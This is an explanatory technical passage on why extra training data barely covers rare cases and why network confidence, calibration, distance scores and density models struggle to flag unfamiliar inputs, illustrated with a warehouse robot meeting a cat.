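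Small samples are shakier still. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, work through a case in which a language model answered the same question fifteen times: which oil producer is a close ally of the United States? It named Saudi Arabia eight times, Iran and Kuwait twice each, and Russia, Qatar and Iraq once each. Three answers out of fifteen were singletons, so the estimate is 0.20, close to the 0.21 that they take as the true value. But if the model had named Saudi Arabia once more in place of Iraq, the estimate would have dropped to 0.13. They propose a correction that pulls the estimate towards one half when singletons carry much of the weight. In this example it only moves the figure from 0.200 to 0.204. (The same estimator appears in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which applies it to facts that occur only once in a language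 model's training text.)

For a developer, the bigger difficulty is that someone has to decide what counts as a kind. If the kinds are the robot's three labels, each has thousands of images, so there are no singletons and the estimated missing mass is zero, whether or not the robot will encounter cats. If every distinct arrangement of pixels is a kind, nearly every image is a singleton and the estimate is close to 100%. A useful estimate lies somewhere in between and depends on how finely people sort the images. It also applies only to further samples from the same source, not to a different warehouse. Because the estimate is a single number for the whole collection, the developer might learn that 1.2% of the coming images will show something new, but not which ones.

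### How slowly the tail shrinks

The 100,000 equally rare oddities were a simplification. In many real collections, such as the words of a language, a few items are very common, and the number of items grows gradually as frequency falls. *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a learning task consists of separate patterns, and that the $k$-th most common pattern has a frequency proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1. The closer $\alpha$ is to 1, the more of the total probability lies in the rare patterns.

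From this they derive how fast the uncovered remainder shrinks as the number of samples $D$ grows. A pattern is likely to be in the data once its expected number of appearances, $D\,p_k$, reaches about one. Since $p_k$ falls as $k^{-\alpha}$, this is true of the patterns up to a rank of roughly

$$k_\star \propto D^{1/\alpha}$$

The total probability of everything beyond rank $k_\star$ is proportional to $k_\star^{-(\alpha-1)}$. Putting the two together gives

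$$\text{uncovered remainder} \propto D^{-(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$$

To halve the remainder, a developer must therefore multiply the data by $2^{\alpha/(\alpha-1)}$.

| $\alpha$ | Exponent $(\alpha-1)/\alpha$ | Data needed to halve the remainder | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 1.2 | 0.17 | 64 times | 1 million times |
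| 1.1 | 0.09 | about 2,000 times | 100 billion times |

At $\alpha = 1.1$, a developer with a million examples would need about two billion to halve what is missing. If the network must see each pattern ten times to learn it, the developer needs roughly ten times as much data at every stage, but the exponent stays the same.

Measured learning curves have exponents in this range. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, cite values of 0.35 to 0.48 for machine translation and 0.095 for a large language model. Halving the loss would then take about four to seven times as much data for translation and about 1,500 times as much for the language model. The agreement is suggestive, but it doesn't show that missing patterns are the cause, since other theories also predict curves of this shape. (Bi and Calhoun, for instance, derive the exponent from redundancy in the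 data in *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws* (2025), though with inconsistent notation.)

The derivation by Zou and colleagues also assumes that a network has learned nothing about a pattern that is absent from its data. Real networks often have, as when the robot correctly labels a bright green box without ever having seen one. The exponent is therefore better evidence of how slowly coverage grows than of how slowly errors must fall.

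### What familiar examples repeat

Most of the extra data falls in regions that the existing data already covers. It still helps the network place the boundaries between labels more precisely, but this benefit shrinks quickly as the data grows.

Suppose a system has to learn the length at which a warehouse stops calling a carton "small". The limit is somewhere between zero and one metre, and the system is trained on correctly labelled cartons of random lengths. These examples show only that the limit lies between the longest "small" carton and the shortest "large" one. After 100 cartons, this gap averages about two centimetres. The next carton narrows the gap only if its length falls inside it, which has a probability of about 2%. After 1,000 cartons the probability is 0.2%, so 998 out of every thousand new labels could already be inferred from the earlier ones.

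Sorscher and colleagues studied the same effect in a perceptron, a simple classifier that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the sum is positive. One perceptron, the teacher, labeled random inputs, and another, the student, learned from them. The student's error falls in proportion to 1/(sample size), a classical result, so cutting the error to a tenth takes ten times the data. They also calculated that each new random example narrows down the student's possible weights by an amount that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

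In theory, discarding easy examples can prevent the decline. If someone ranks the examples by their distance from the teacher's boundary and discards a growing share of the easy ones as the collection grows, each remaining example keeps adding a fixed amount of information. The error then falls exponentially with the number of examples kept. But Sorscher and colleagues found that with an imperfect ranking, the exponential improvement eventually gives way to the usual slow one.

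Experiments on photographs also show considerable redundancy, though less than the theory might suggest. In earlier work that Sorscher and colleagues describe, researchers used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They trained about ten networks briefly, ranked the images by the size of the networks' errors, and discarded the half with the smallest errors. A new network trained on the other half lost no accuracy. For CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, they could discard a quarter of the images.

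ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, was harder to cut. Sorscher and colleagues could discard 20% of it without losing accuracy. Their method, which needed no labels, grouped the images by similarity and treated those nearest the centre of a group as easy. Most of the ranking methods they tested that had worked on small collections did poorly on ImageNet, perhaps because its makers had already filtered out many uninformative images. All the methods also made the categories more unequal in size, which reduced accuracy until the researchers corrected for it.

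Those results date from 2022 and earlier, but newer work on much larger collections has found similar results. Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can 5.500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, trained models to generate driving video from a single opening frame. In one experiment they kept the amount of training constant, at 12.5 million clips of 2.5 seconds, but drew the clips from smaller and smaller pools of footage. Cutting the pool from 5,500 hours to 55 raised the loss only from 0.0939 to 0.0980. In another experiment, making the model about eight times larger lowered the loss from 0.0967 to 0.0828, a change more than three times as big. The results got sharply worse only at 5.5 hours of footage, which the model had to go through nearly 2,000 times.

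The experiment shows that most footage is redundant for ordinary driving, but leaves open how much training on 5,500 hours instead of 55 would help in a rare emergency. Besnier and colleagues tested a single model size, and the test clips came from the same mix of countries and conditions as the training clips. An event that happens once in 1,000 hours would appear five or six times in the full collection, on average, and would have about a 5% chance of appearing in the 55-hour pool. Yet it would account for fewer than one test clip in a million, too few to noticeably change the loss.

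### Duplicates and repeated passes

Developers routinely remove exact copies and near-copies of web pages from text collections, but the remaining pages can still repeat the same information in different words. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, converted 192 million web documents, already cleared of copies, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. They measured how similar each document was to its nearest neighbour in samples of different sizes. Neighbours get closer as any collection grows, but beyond about ten million documents they got closer much faster than the trend in smaller samples predicted. In a collection of machine-written text, this happened at a tenth of that size.

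Whether a document and its translation count as duplicates also depends on the model. Kazdan and colleagues compared the weight changes that each would cause in training. The changes had little in common in weak models, but their directions became more similar as models became more capable. A capable model therefore learns less from reading the translation after the original.

They summarise the effect in a formula for the effective number of documents. If $n$ documents are spread evenly over $K$ distinct meanings, and $\rho$ measures how similar the weight changes from two documents with the same meaning are, then

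$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + \rho\,(n-1)/K}$$

With 1,000 meanings and $\rho = 0.5$, the first 1,000 documents are equivalent to about 670 independent ones, the first 10,000 to about 1,670, and a million to just under 2,000. Adding more documents about the same meanings can never raise the total above 2,000. This limit does not apply to a collection that adds new meanings as it grows.

Researchers tested how limited variety affects training by training models on pools of text of different sizes and letting documents repeat. The smallest models were hardly affected, but larger ones did increasingly badly compared with models that had nearly unlimited unique text. The experiments repeated whole documents exactly, which is harsher than paraphrasing them, and the largest model had only 344 million weights, so the results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size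 in today's largest systems.

Developers who run out of new text often go over the old text again, and this does help at first. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of language models for up to 16 passes over the same data. The simplest version of their formula for the loss of a model with $N$ weights, after $R$ repeat passes over $U$ unique words or word fragments, is

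$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{\bigl(U(1+R)\bigr)^{b}} + P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}$$

The term with $B$ shrinks with each pass over the data, but by less each time. The last term is the penalty for overfitting, in which the model learns accidental details of its examples, and it grows with every pass. Eventually another pass does more harm than good, and this happens sooner for a large model with little data. One comparison used 500 million unique tokens (words or fragments of words) and a fixed amount of computation. An older formula that leaves out overfitting gave ten passes with a model of 700 million weights as the best choice. Lovelace and colleagues' formula gave three passes with a model of 2.2 billion weights, and that model predicted held-out text better.

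The driving models could be trained on the same data for about 200 passes with little harm, far more than the language models could. Besnier and colleagues suggest that this is because their training method adds fresh random noise to a clip each time it is used, so the model never trains on exactly the same input twice. But repeating data, with or without added noise, doesn't improve coverage. Only independent samples count towards $D$ in the expression $(1-p)^D$, and further passes can't add a situation that is missing from the data.

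### Where more data does help

Random collection does eventually capture rare situations, so the case against more data can be overstated. A robot that processes 10,000 images in a shift needs about 300 shifts to record three million, but a fleet of 100 needs only three. A company with many machines in use may therefore record a one-in-a-million situation fairly quickly. The harder part is finding it among three million images and getting someone to label it.

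Training on broad data also teaches a network features that are useful well beyond the training examples. Sorscher and colleagues took a network already trained on ImageNet-21K, a very large and varied set of photographs, and trained it further on CIFAR-10. It did at least as well with 10% of CIFAR-10 as with all of it. A network that has learned about edges, fur and wheels from one set of pictures doesn't have to learn them again for the next. So counting the situations missing from the training data overstates how many of them a broadly trained model will get wrong. Broad data helps the model answer correctly, but it doesn't give the model a way to report that a picture is unusual.

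Easy, typical examples are valuable too when data is scarce. In the perceptron calculations, keeping only the hardest examples from a small collection gave worse results than keeping a random selection, and keeping the easiest gave better ones. Sorscher and colleagues found the same reversal in a deep network trained on CIFAR-10. A learner with few examples needs to get the rough position of the boundary right, and unusual cases can mislead it. A startup with 500 warehouse images should therefore collect more ordinary boxes. The returns diminish once it has plenty of them. (More familiar data also reduces epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from having seen too little, but mainly around inputs like those it contains.)

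### Why not collect only what is missing?

If most new examples are redundant, developers can use active learning to try to pay for labels only on the useful ones. They train a model on a small labeled set, use it to score every example in a large unlabeled pool, have people label the examples with the highest scores, and train again. The score is meant to predict how much the model would gain from a label.

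In the carton problem, a system that could choose its cartons would always ask about one in the middle of the gap, and each answer would halve it. Ten labels would shrink the gap from one metre to one millimetre, whereas choosing cartons at random would take about 2,000. Active learning has also saved many labels on some real tasks, such as sorting texts by topic and recognising objects.

*Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested eight active learning methods on a more open-ended task, visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about photographs. Some methods picked the questions on which the model was least confident, some picked those on which several versions of the model disagreed, and others picked questions unlike any in the labeled set. Across five models and four data sets, the methods did little or no better than choosing questions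 at random, and sometimes did worse. This held even on a simplified set of about 5,000 questions with only 20 possible answers, all of them sports.

Karamcheti and colleagues traced the failure to collective outliers, their term for groups of questions that a model cannot learn to answer from its data. Some require reading the words painted on a car. Others require outside knowledge, such as what a symbol on a blanket means, or are too vague to have one right answer, like "What is on the shelf?" The model stays uncertain about these questions no matter how many people label, so the active learning methods kept selecting more of them. Active learning improved as the researchers removed more of these questions from the pool.

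Redundancy also limited the gains from choosing which questions to label. On the largest natural data set, a model that had learned from 200,000 labeled questions gained only about 2% in accuracy from the next 200,000. When the whole remaining pool adds so little, even a perfect choice from it can't improve accuracy much on that test.

Later evidence from a very different field is only slightly more encouraging. Ren, Lahrichi and colleagues (2023), in *Does Deep Active Learning Work in the Wild?*, compared eleven methods on eight problems in science and engineering where the answer is a number, such as the drag on a yacht's hull. They varied the number of candidates the method examines for each one it selects, from 2 to 64. Eight of the eleven methods did worse than random choice in at least some cases. With too few candidates, the method has little to choose from, and with too many, its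 top choices tend to be nearly identical because they sit around the same high-scoring point. The best setting differed from problem to problem, and finding it takes extra labels, which these methods are meant to save.

The three methods that always beat random choice, though narrowly, all favoured variety among the examples they selected. This gives some support to choosing examples by their distance from known ones instead of by the model's uncertainty. But Karamcheti and colleagues had also tried a method of this type, without success. Distance seems to work better when a few measurements describe each input, as in most of Ren and colleagues' problems, than when the input is a photograph with a question.

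Developers have other ways to find gaps. They can list conditions such as snow or broken lights and record them, or study the cases in which a system failed. They can also generate artificial examples. Besnier and colleagues point out that video models can produce dangerous driving scenes that no test fleet could safely record. These methods help with gaps that somebody has thought of or already run into. To find the others, a developer needs a method that picks them out of the unlabeled data.

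Suppose the robot's developers have stored ten million unlabeled images, a hundred of which show cats, and can afford to label 10,000. If they choose images at random, they have about a 10% chance of including at least one cat. Choosing the images with the lowest confidence would be no better if the network assigns 97% probability to "box" whenever it sees a cat, because thousands of awkwardly photographed pallets would get lower confidence and be chosen first. A method that ranked half of the cats among its top 10,000 images would solve the collection problem. It would also be a good OOD detector for cats, since the same score and cut-off would flag one image in a thousand and catch half of the cats.

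## Why does a network's confidence not reveal that an input is new?

A network's confidence can be high even if none of its known labels is right, because confidence only compares those labels with one another. Every classifier already computes confidence, so it would be a convenient novelty signal if, for example, the warehouse network were sure about boxes and unsure about cats. Networks do tend to be less confident about unfamiliar inputs, but the difference is often too small to be very useful.

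### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a typical classifier computes one number for each label, called a score or logit, which can be positive or negative. A formula called softmax then turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ labels into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The results are always positive and add up to one. Suppose the cat's image gets a score of 5 for "box", 1 for "pallet" and 0.5 for "person". The exponentials are about 148.4, 2.7 and 1.6, so the network outputs 97% for "box", 2% for "pallet" and 1% for "person". All the probability is divided among the three labels, which leaves none for the possibility that all three are wrong.

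Softmax also discards the general level of the scores. If the cat had scored −5, −9 and −9.5 instead, each exponential would be smaller by the same factor, and the probabilities would be exactly the same. So even if low scores for every label were a sign that the image matched nothing, the confidence wouldn't show it. (Some detectors therefore use the highest raw score instead of the highest probability.)

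Classifiers usually learn these scores by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label $y$:

$$l = -\log p_y$$

The loss is 0.69 if the network gives the correct label a probability of 50%, 0.03 at 97% and 0.001 at 99.9%. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cites a standard result that the expected loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the true probabilities of the labels. But as with the test score, the average includes no cats, so the network's output for a cat doesn't affect the loss. *GIM* (2020), which proposes a different loss function, makes the same criticism, that networks learn to tell the known classes apart without accounting for inputs that may belong to none of them.

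A network's output for a new kind of input depends on features that it learned for other purposes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then gave it pictures of dogs. It confidently labeled the dogs as trucks, and its confidence covered the same range as it did for real trucks. Telling cars from trucks had not required it to learn features that separate dogs from trucks.

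### Far from the data, confidence approaches 100%

For one large family of networks, high confidence on strange inputs is mathematically guaranteed. Each unit in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU (rectified linear unit). As long as no unit switches between zero and a positive output, each of the network's scores is a linear function of the input. The network thus divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own linear formula.

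Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used this to prove what happens when someone takes an input $x$ and multiplies all its values by a growing number $\alpha$. The input then moves along a straight line. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one can never enter it again, and since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually stays in one of them for good. From there on, the score for label $k$ is

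$$z_k = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are constants of that region. Unless two labels have identical $v_k$, the gaps between the scores keep growing in proportion to $\alpha$ for almost every starting input. Softmax depends on those gaps. With two labels whose scores are $2s$ and $s$, the confidence is

$$\frac{e^{2s}}{e^{2s}+e^{s}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

This is 73% at $s=1$, 99.3% at $s=5$ and 99.995% at $s=10$, even though the first score is always exactly twice the second.

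Dividing all the scores by a fixed number doesn't solve the problem, because a large enough $\alpha$ offsets the division. Hein and colleagues contrast this with radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on the distance to the training examples. Far from all of those examples, the scores approach zero, so softmax gives the labels nearly equal probabilities. High confidence far from the data therefore comes from combining softmax with scores that grow without limit, not from softmax alone.

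They also tried the construction on real networks by scaling up images of random noise until the confidence reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers.

A photograph of a cat is not far from the training data in this sense. Pixels have a maximum brightness, so multiplying an image by 28 doesn't produce a valid image, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images. When they forced the scaled noise back into the permitted range, at least 98.7% of the results still had a confidence above 95%. Some valid images therefore get absurdly high confidence, but an ordinary camera is unlikely to record them. Experiments are needed to show how networks behave on pictures of unfamiliar things, and Hein and colleagues measured the average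 confidence for several combinations of training and test datasets.

| Network trained on | Familiar test images | Unfamiliar pictures | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.1% | Letters 82.1%, clothing 65.4% | 46.3% |
| House numbers | 98.0% | CIFAR-10 73.2%, classrooms 72.2% | 72.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | House numbers 80.0%, classrooms 73.8% | 82.5% |

Confidence is lower on unfamiliar images in every case, but still high on images that no label fits. The CIFAR-10 network's FPR@95 on unfamiliar images ranged from 67% to 78% across collections.

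### What happens on ordinary photographs

In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) explain why confidence usually drops on unfamiliar pictures, though one might expect the opposite from the theorem. They describe a deep network as a filter that lets through only the features that help to tell its labels apart. A picture with few of those features produces weak signals in the last layer, and a picture with some of them usually produces an unusual combination of signals. Both tend to bring the probabilities closer together. To test this, they trained a network on digits reduced to 9 × 9 black or white pixels, then fed it more than 100 million random patterns. The patterns that received the highest confidence all looked somewhat like digits.

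They condense the idea into an approximate formula. If $m$ is the strength of the features and $c$ measures how well their combination fits the nearest label (1 is a perfect fit), then

$$\text{confidence} \approx \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\,e^{-m\left(c + \frac{1}{K-1}\right)}}$$

With three labels, a typical box might have $m=6$ and $c=1$, which gives a confidence of 99.98%. An unfamiliar object with weak features in an odd combination, say $m=2$ and $c=0.5$, gets 79%. If the features are strong instead, with $m=6$ and $c=0.5$, the confidence rises to 99.5%. The formula rests on simplifying assumptions, but it shows how strong features can produce high confidence even when their combination is unusual.

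Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a related pattern across eight data sets of images and text. As inputs became less familiar, the networks' predictions drifted towards a fixed output, the one that would minimise the training loss if the network couldn't see its input. For a classifier, that output is the share of each label in the training data, so the warehouse network would drift towards 60% "box", 30% "pallet" and 10% "person". Kang and colleagues traced this to the weak signals that unfamiliar inputs produce in the later layers. The output then depends mostly on constants built into the network, which after training give roughly this default answer.

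This makes confidence somewhat useful as a warning that an input is unfamiliar. But Kang and colleagues measured averages over collections of images, so individual images could still get confident labels. They also found exceptions, such as adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead a network, and they don't claim to know exactly when the pattern holds. The default answer has low confidence only if the training labels are reasonably balanced. If 98% of the warehouse images showed boxes, a network that had reverted completely to its default answer would still be 98% confident in "box".

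Pearce and colleagues also estimated why confidence sometimes fails. They trained networks on each of five image collections (digits, clothing, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and used the other four as unfamiliar images. A score computed from the softmax probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.884. They then fitted a statistical model to the last-layer features of the training images and scored new images by how unusual their features were, which raised the AUROC to 0.926. They attribute the 0.042 difference to errors of softmax, such as giving high confidence to features unlike any in training. They argue that the remaining 0.074, short of a perfect score of 1, comes from overlap, where an unfamiliar image produces the same features as a familiar one.

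If the warehouse network recognises boxes by a compact brown shape on the floor, a curled-up brown cat could produce nearly the same features, and nothing computed from those features could distinguish the cat from a box. The exact split between the two causes is uncertain, because any weakness in the statistical model would also count as overlap. Still, the split suggests that the runaway confidence described by the ReLU theorem is the smaller problem for ordinary photographs.

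Broader training reduced the overlap. When Pearce and colleagues adapted a network already trained on ImageNet to five new tasks, the average AUROC of the softmax score rose to 0.995. But the tasks had little in common (they included satellite images, cancer images, pets and flowers), and each network only had to recognise images from the other tasks as unfamiliar. Telling a flower from a satellite image is much easier than telling a new kind of object from similar familiar ones.

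### Doubt about the label and doubt about familiarity

Low confidence can also come from a familiar image with no clear label, like the loaded pallet that could pass for a box. Li and colleagues argue that scores based on confidence are therefore the wrong measure of novelty, because they reflect doubt about which known label is right rather than doubt about whether the input comes from the familiar distribution.

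They tested the difference on ImageNet, which gives each photograph one label even though many show several objects. Other researchers had asked people to list every label that applied, and Li and colleagues used these lists to pick out the test images with more than one correct label. Five models, from a small network to a very large one, were considerably less certain about these images than about the rest of the test set. Their confidence scores separated these images from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of objects outside ImageNet's categories, with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The images were deliberately chosen to be hard, and the same scores do better on ImageNet as a whole. But such pictures are common. A photograph of a desk with a keyboard, a mouse and a cup contains nothing new, yet a detector based on confidence might well flag it as new.

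The models also made the opposite mistake. They were as confident about images of striped patterns, which belong to none of ImageNet's categories, as they were about familiar objects, so all the confidence-based scores did about as well as guessing at telling the two apart.

Li and colleagues then tested 14 image models against three unfamiliar collections: ImageNet-OOD, textures, and pictures of plants and animals. With the highest softmax probability as the score and a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, an average of 66.5% of unfamiliar images also passed as familiar (a metric called FPR@95). Three other scores computed from the network's outputs also averaged over 60%. At the 66.5% rate, a robot that processed 10,000 familiar images and 30 unfamiliar ones would correctly flag about ten of the unfamiliar ones and raise about 500 false alarms.

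Individual models varied widely around these averages. ResNet-18, a small network trained on ImageNet alone, accepted 83% of the ImageNet-OOD pictures and 71% of the textures. DINOv2, a much larger model pretrained on images collected from the internet, did better but still accepted 56% and 48%.

They also tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The FPR@95 was about 95% on sentence pairs taken from image captions, which is no better than guessing, and between 83% and 88% on questions paired with text from Wikipedia. The caption result is weaker evidence of failure than it looks, because those pairs use the same three labels that BART was trained on. BART's confident answers may well have been right, as with the bright green box, so flagging the pairs as coming from a new source would not necessarily have prevented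 any mistakes.

### Why a calibrated network can still be wrong about a cat

In an example from Guo and colleagues, a calibrated network that makes 100 predictions with 80% confidence should get 80 of them right. To measure how far a network falls short of this, researchers sort its $n$ predictions into groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of similar confidence and average the gap between accuracy and confidence:

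$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Expected calibration error measures the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, and is zero for a perfectly calibrated network. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that the larger networks of the time were badly overconfident, unlike earlier and smaller ones. One reason is that the cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so a network that already labels nearly every training example correctly can still lower the loss by becoming more confident. In one training run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the probabilities got worse. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have chosen the more overconfident version.

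Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by one number $T$, chosen so that the probabilities best fit a set of held-out images. With $T=2$, the cat's scores of 5, 1 and 0.5 become 2.5, 0.5 and 0.25, and the confidence in "box" falls from 97% to 81%. But a real box with the same three scores would also fall to 81%, so the two images remain as hard to tell apart as before.

Calibration is an average, so it can also hide errors on rare inputs. Suppose the warehouse network makes 1,000 predictions at 97% confidence and 970 of them are right. Ten cats then arrive, and the network wrongly labels each one "box", also at 97% confidence. Its accuracy at that confidence level falls only to 970 out of 1,010, or about 96%, so the calibration error is about one percentage point.

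Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the training images, the images used to choose $T$ and the test images all come from the same distribution. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large 2019 comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse when the distribution shifted. So if a network's predictions made with 97% confidence are right 97% of the time in one warehouse, they may not be in another, even if no cats ever appear there.

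### How much information confidence still carries

Despite these problems, confidence is useful for ranking inputs, even when its absolute value is misleading. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the simplest method, now called maximum softmax probability (MSP), which flags an input if its highest class probability falls below a threshold. The paper's digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, but it usually gave real digits even more, so confidence separated the two with an AUROC of 0.90. A network trained on CIFAR-10 separated CIFAR-10 test images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95.

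The method worked less well when the new inputs resembled the old ones. For a program trained on newspaper text to identify parts of speech, the AUROC was 0.80 on tweets but only 0.61 on blogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's. The average confidence on blogs was 93%. This weakness matters in practice because people, too, would often overlook inputs that closely resemble the training data.

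Later methods have improved only slightly on MSP. Pearce and colleagues report that softmax confidence reaches an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.99 on common tests, and that methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add only 0.01 to 0.05. Even Li and colleagues, who consider the whole approach misguided, call MSP "still highly competitive".

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, compared MSP and 20 other detectors on 56 versions of the same network, ResNet-50, trained on the same images by different methods. No detector was best throughout, and a more accurate classifier did not always provide a better novelty signal. Averaged over all the detectors, the signal improved with accuracy up to the level of the standard network, about 76%, then declined slightly. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline to training methods that raise accuracy by blending images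 or softening labels, because these also narrow the range of the network's highest scores. A developer who upgrades to a more accurate model should therefore test the detector again.

Kang and colleagues suggest making use of a network's tendency to fall back on a default answer. They trained networks to predict the reward for each possible choice, with +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If a label has a share $q$ of the training data, its average reward is

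$$q - 4(1-q) = 5q - 4$$

In the warehouse, the average rewards are −1 for "box", −2.5 for "pallet" and −3.5 for "person". A network that fell back on these averages when shown a cat would abstain, because abstaining earns 0, the highest of the four values. This worked surprisingly well on unfamiliar inputs in their experiments. It still fails for a cat whose features look like those of a box, and it works only if no label is too common. If boxes made up 90% of the training images, their average reward would be +0.5, and the default answer would be "box".

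## Can a separate detector recognise unfamiliar inputs?

A developer who can't rely on the network's confidence can add a detector that computes the novelty score $S(x)$ another way. The detector might measure how far an input lies from the training examples, estimate how probable such an input is, or learn from sample pictures of unfamiliar things. A recurring difficulty is that the best way to separate unfamiliar from familiar inputs depends on what the unfamiliar ones look like, which the developer usually doesn't know beforehand.

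### Distance from the training examples

The features that a network passes to its last layer form a list of numbers, and images of the same kind tend to have similar features. A distance-based detector therefore averages the features of all training images with label $c$ to get a centre $\mu_c$. It also records how features normally vary around these centres, in a table called the covariance matrix $\Sigma$. For a new image with features $\phi(x)$, it computes

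$$S(x) = \min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centre, which measures each deviation relative to the normal variation. Suppose familiar images typically deviate from their centre by 2 in one feature and by 0.5 in a second, unrelated feature. An image that is off by 2 only in the first feature scores $(2/2)^2 = 1$, while one that is off by 2 only in the second scores $(2/0.5)^2 = 16$.

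A high score means the input has unusual features, but a new kind of input can have ordinary ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on the airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10, and it labeled 95% of test images correctly. When they used Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs, the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. Like the network trained only on cars and trucks, this one had never needed features that would set dogs apart, and the dogs' features fell among those of the cats.

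Networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories have much richer features, but only a few of these help to separate a given set of unfamiliar images from the familiar ones. The rest add noise to the distance. For four such networks, Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images themselves to find the most useful directions in feature space and measured distance only along those, which raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But with one network, the 32 directions that worked best for the objects in ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse at recognising textures, plants and animals. A developer who has only familiar images can't know which directions to keep.

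Li and colleagues found that adding the distance and confidence scores improved the detection of textures for some networks but gave no clear advantage on their other two test collections. Both scores fail when an unfamiliar animal, such as a dog, has the features of a familiar one, such as a cat.

### How probable is this image?

Another kind of detector uses no labels. It estimates the probability density $p(x)$ of an image under the process that produced the training data, and flags images whose density is low. Some generative models, which learn to produce new examples resembling their training data, can calculate this estimate for any image.

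Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that flagging low-density inputs as unfamiliar can fail completely. Models trained on CIFAR-10, which shows animals and vehicles, gave photographs of house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images, so a detector would have rated the house numbers as more familiar. The models seemed to capture low-level statistics rather than what the pictures show. Photographs of house numbers are smooth and their pixel values vary relatively little, which keeps them close to the average image, where the density is high. For a restricted version of one model, Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues showed that the problem would persist whatever values training gave the weights. They didn't rule out generative models altogether, since other researchers had detected unfamiliar images by using different measures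 or changing the training.

High density is also a poor sign that an input is typical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which is about 11 million times more probable than any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. Yet 100 heads would never occur in practice, because sequences with roughly 60 heads are so much more numerous. A detector based on density would accept 100 heads as the most familiar result. A uniformly grey image can get a high density in the same way.

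One possible remedy is to test for typicality, for example by counting heads and flagging any sequence whose count is far from 60. Li and colleagues object that the result depends on which property the test measures. Sixty heads followed by forty tails has the right count, but it switches between heads and tails only once, whereas a typical sequence switches about 48 times. Choosing a property is much harder for images, which have countless properties to measure.

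Their more basic objection is that $p(x)$ is only half of the comparison. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is unfamiliar are

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{P(\text{familiar}\mid x)} = \frac{p(x\mid \text{OOD})}{p(x\mid\text{familiar})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{OOD})}{P(\text{familiar})}$$

and a model of the familiar data supplies only the denominator of the first fraction. Li and colleagues illustrate this with single numbers in place of images. Familiar values vary around 0 and unfamiliar values around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar values rates −2 and 2 as equally improbable, so the detector scores each value by its distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. If the model wrongly places the centre of the familiar values far below zero, the detector in effect scores larger values as more novel, and the AUROC rises to 0.92. The worse model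 makes the better detector because the unfamiliar values all lie on one side, but nothing in the familiar data reveals which side that is.

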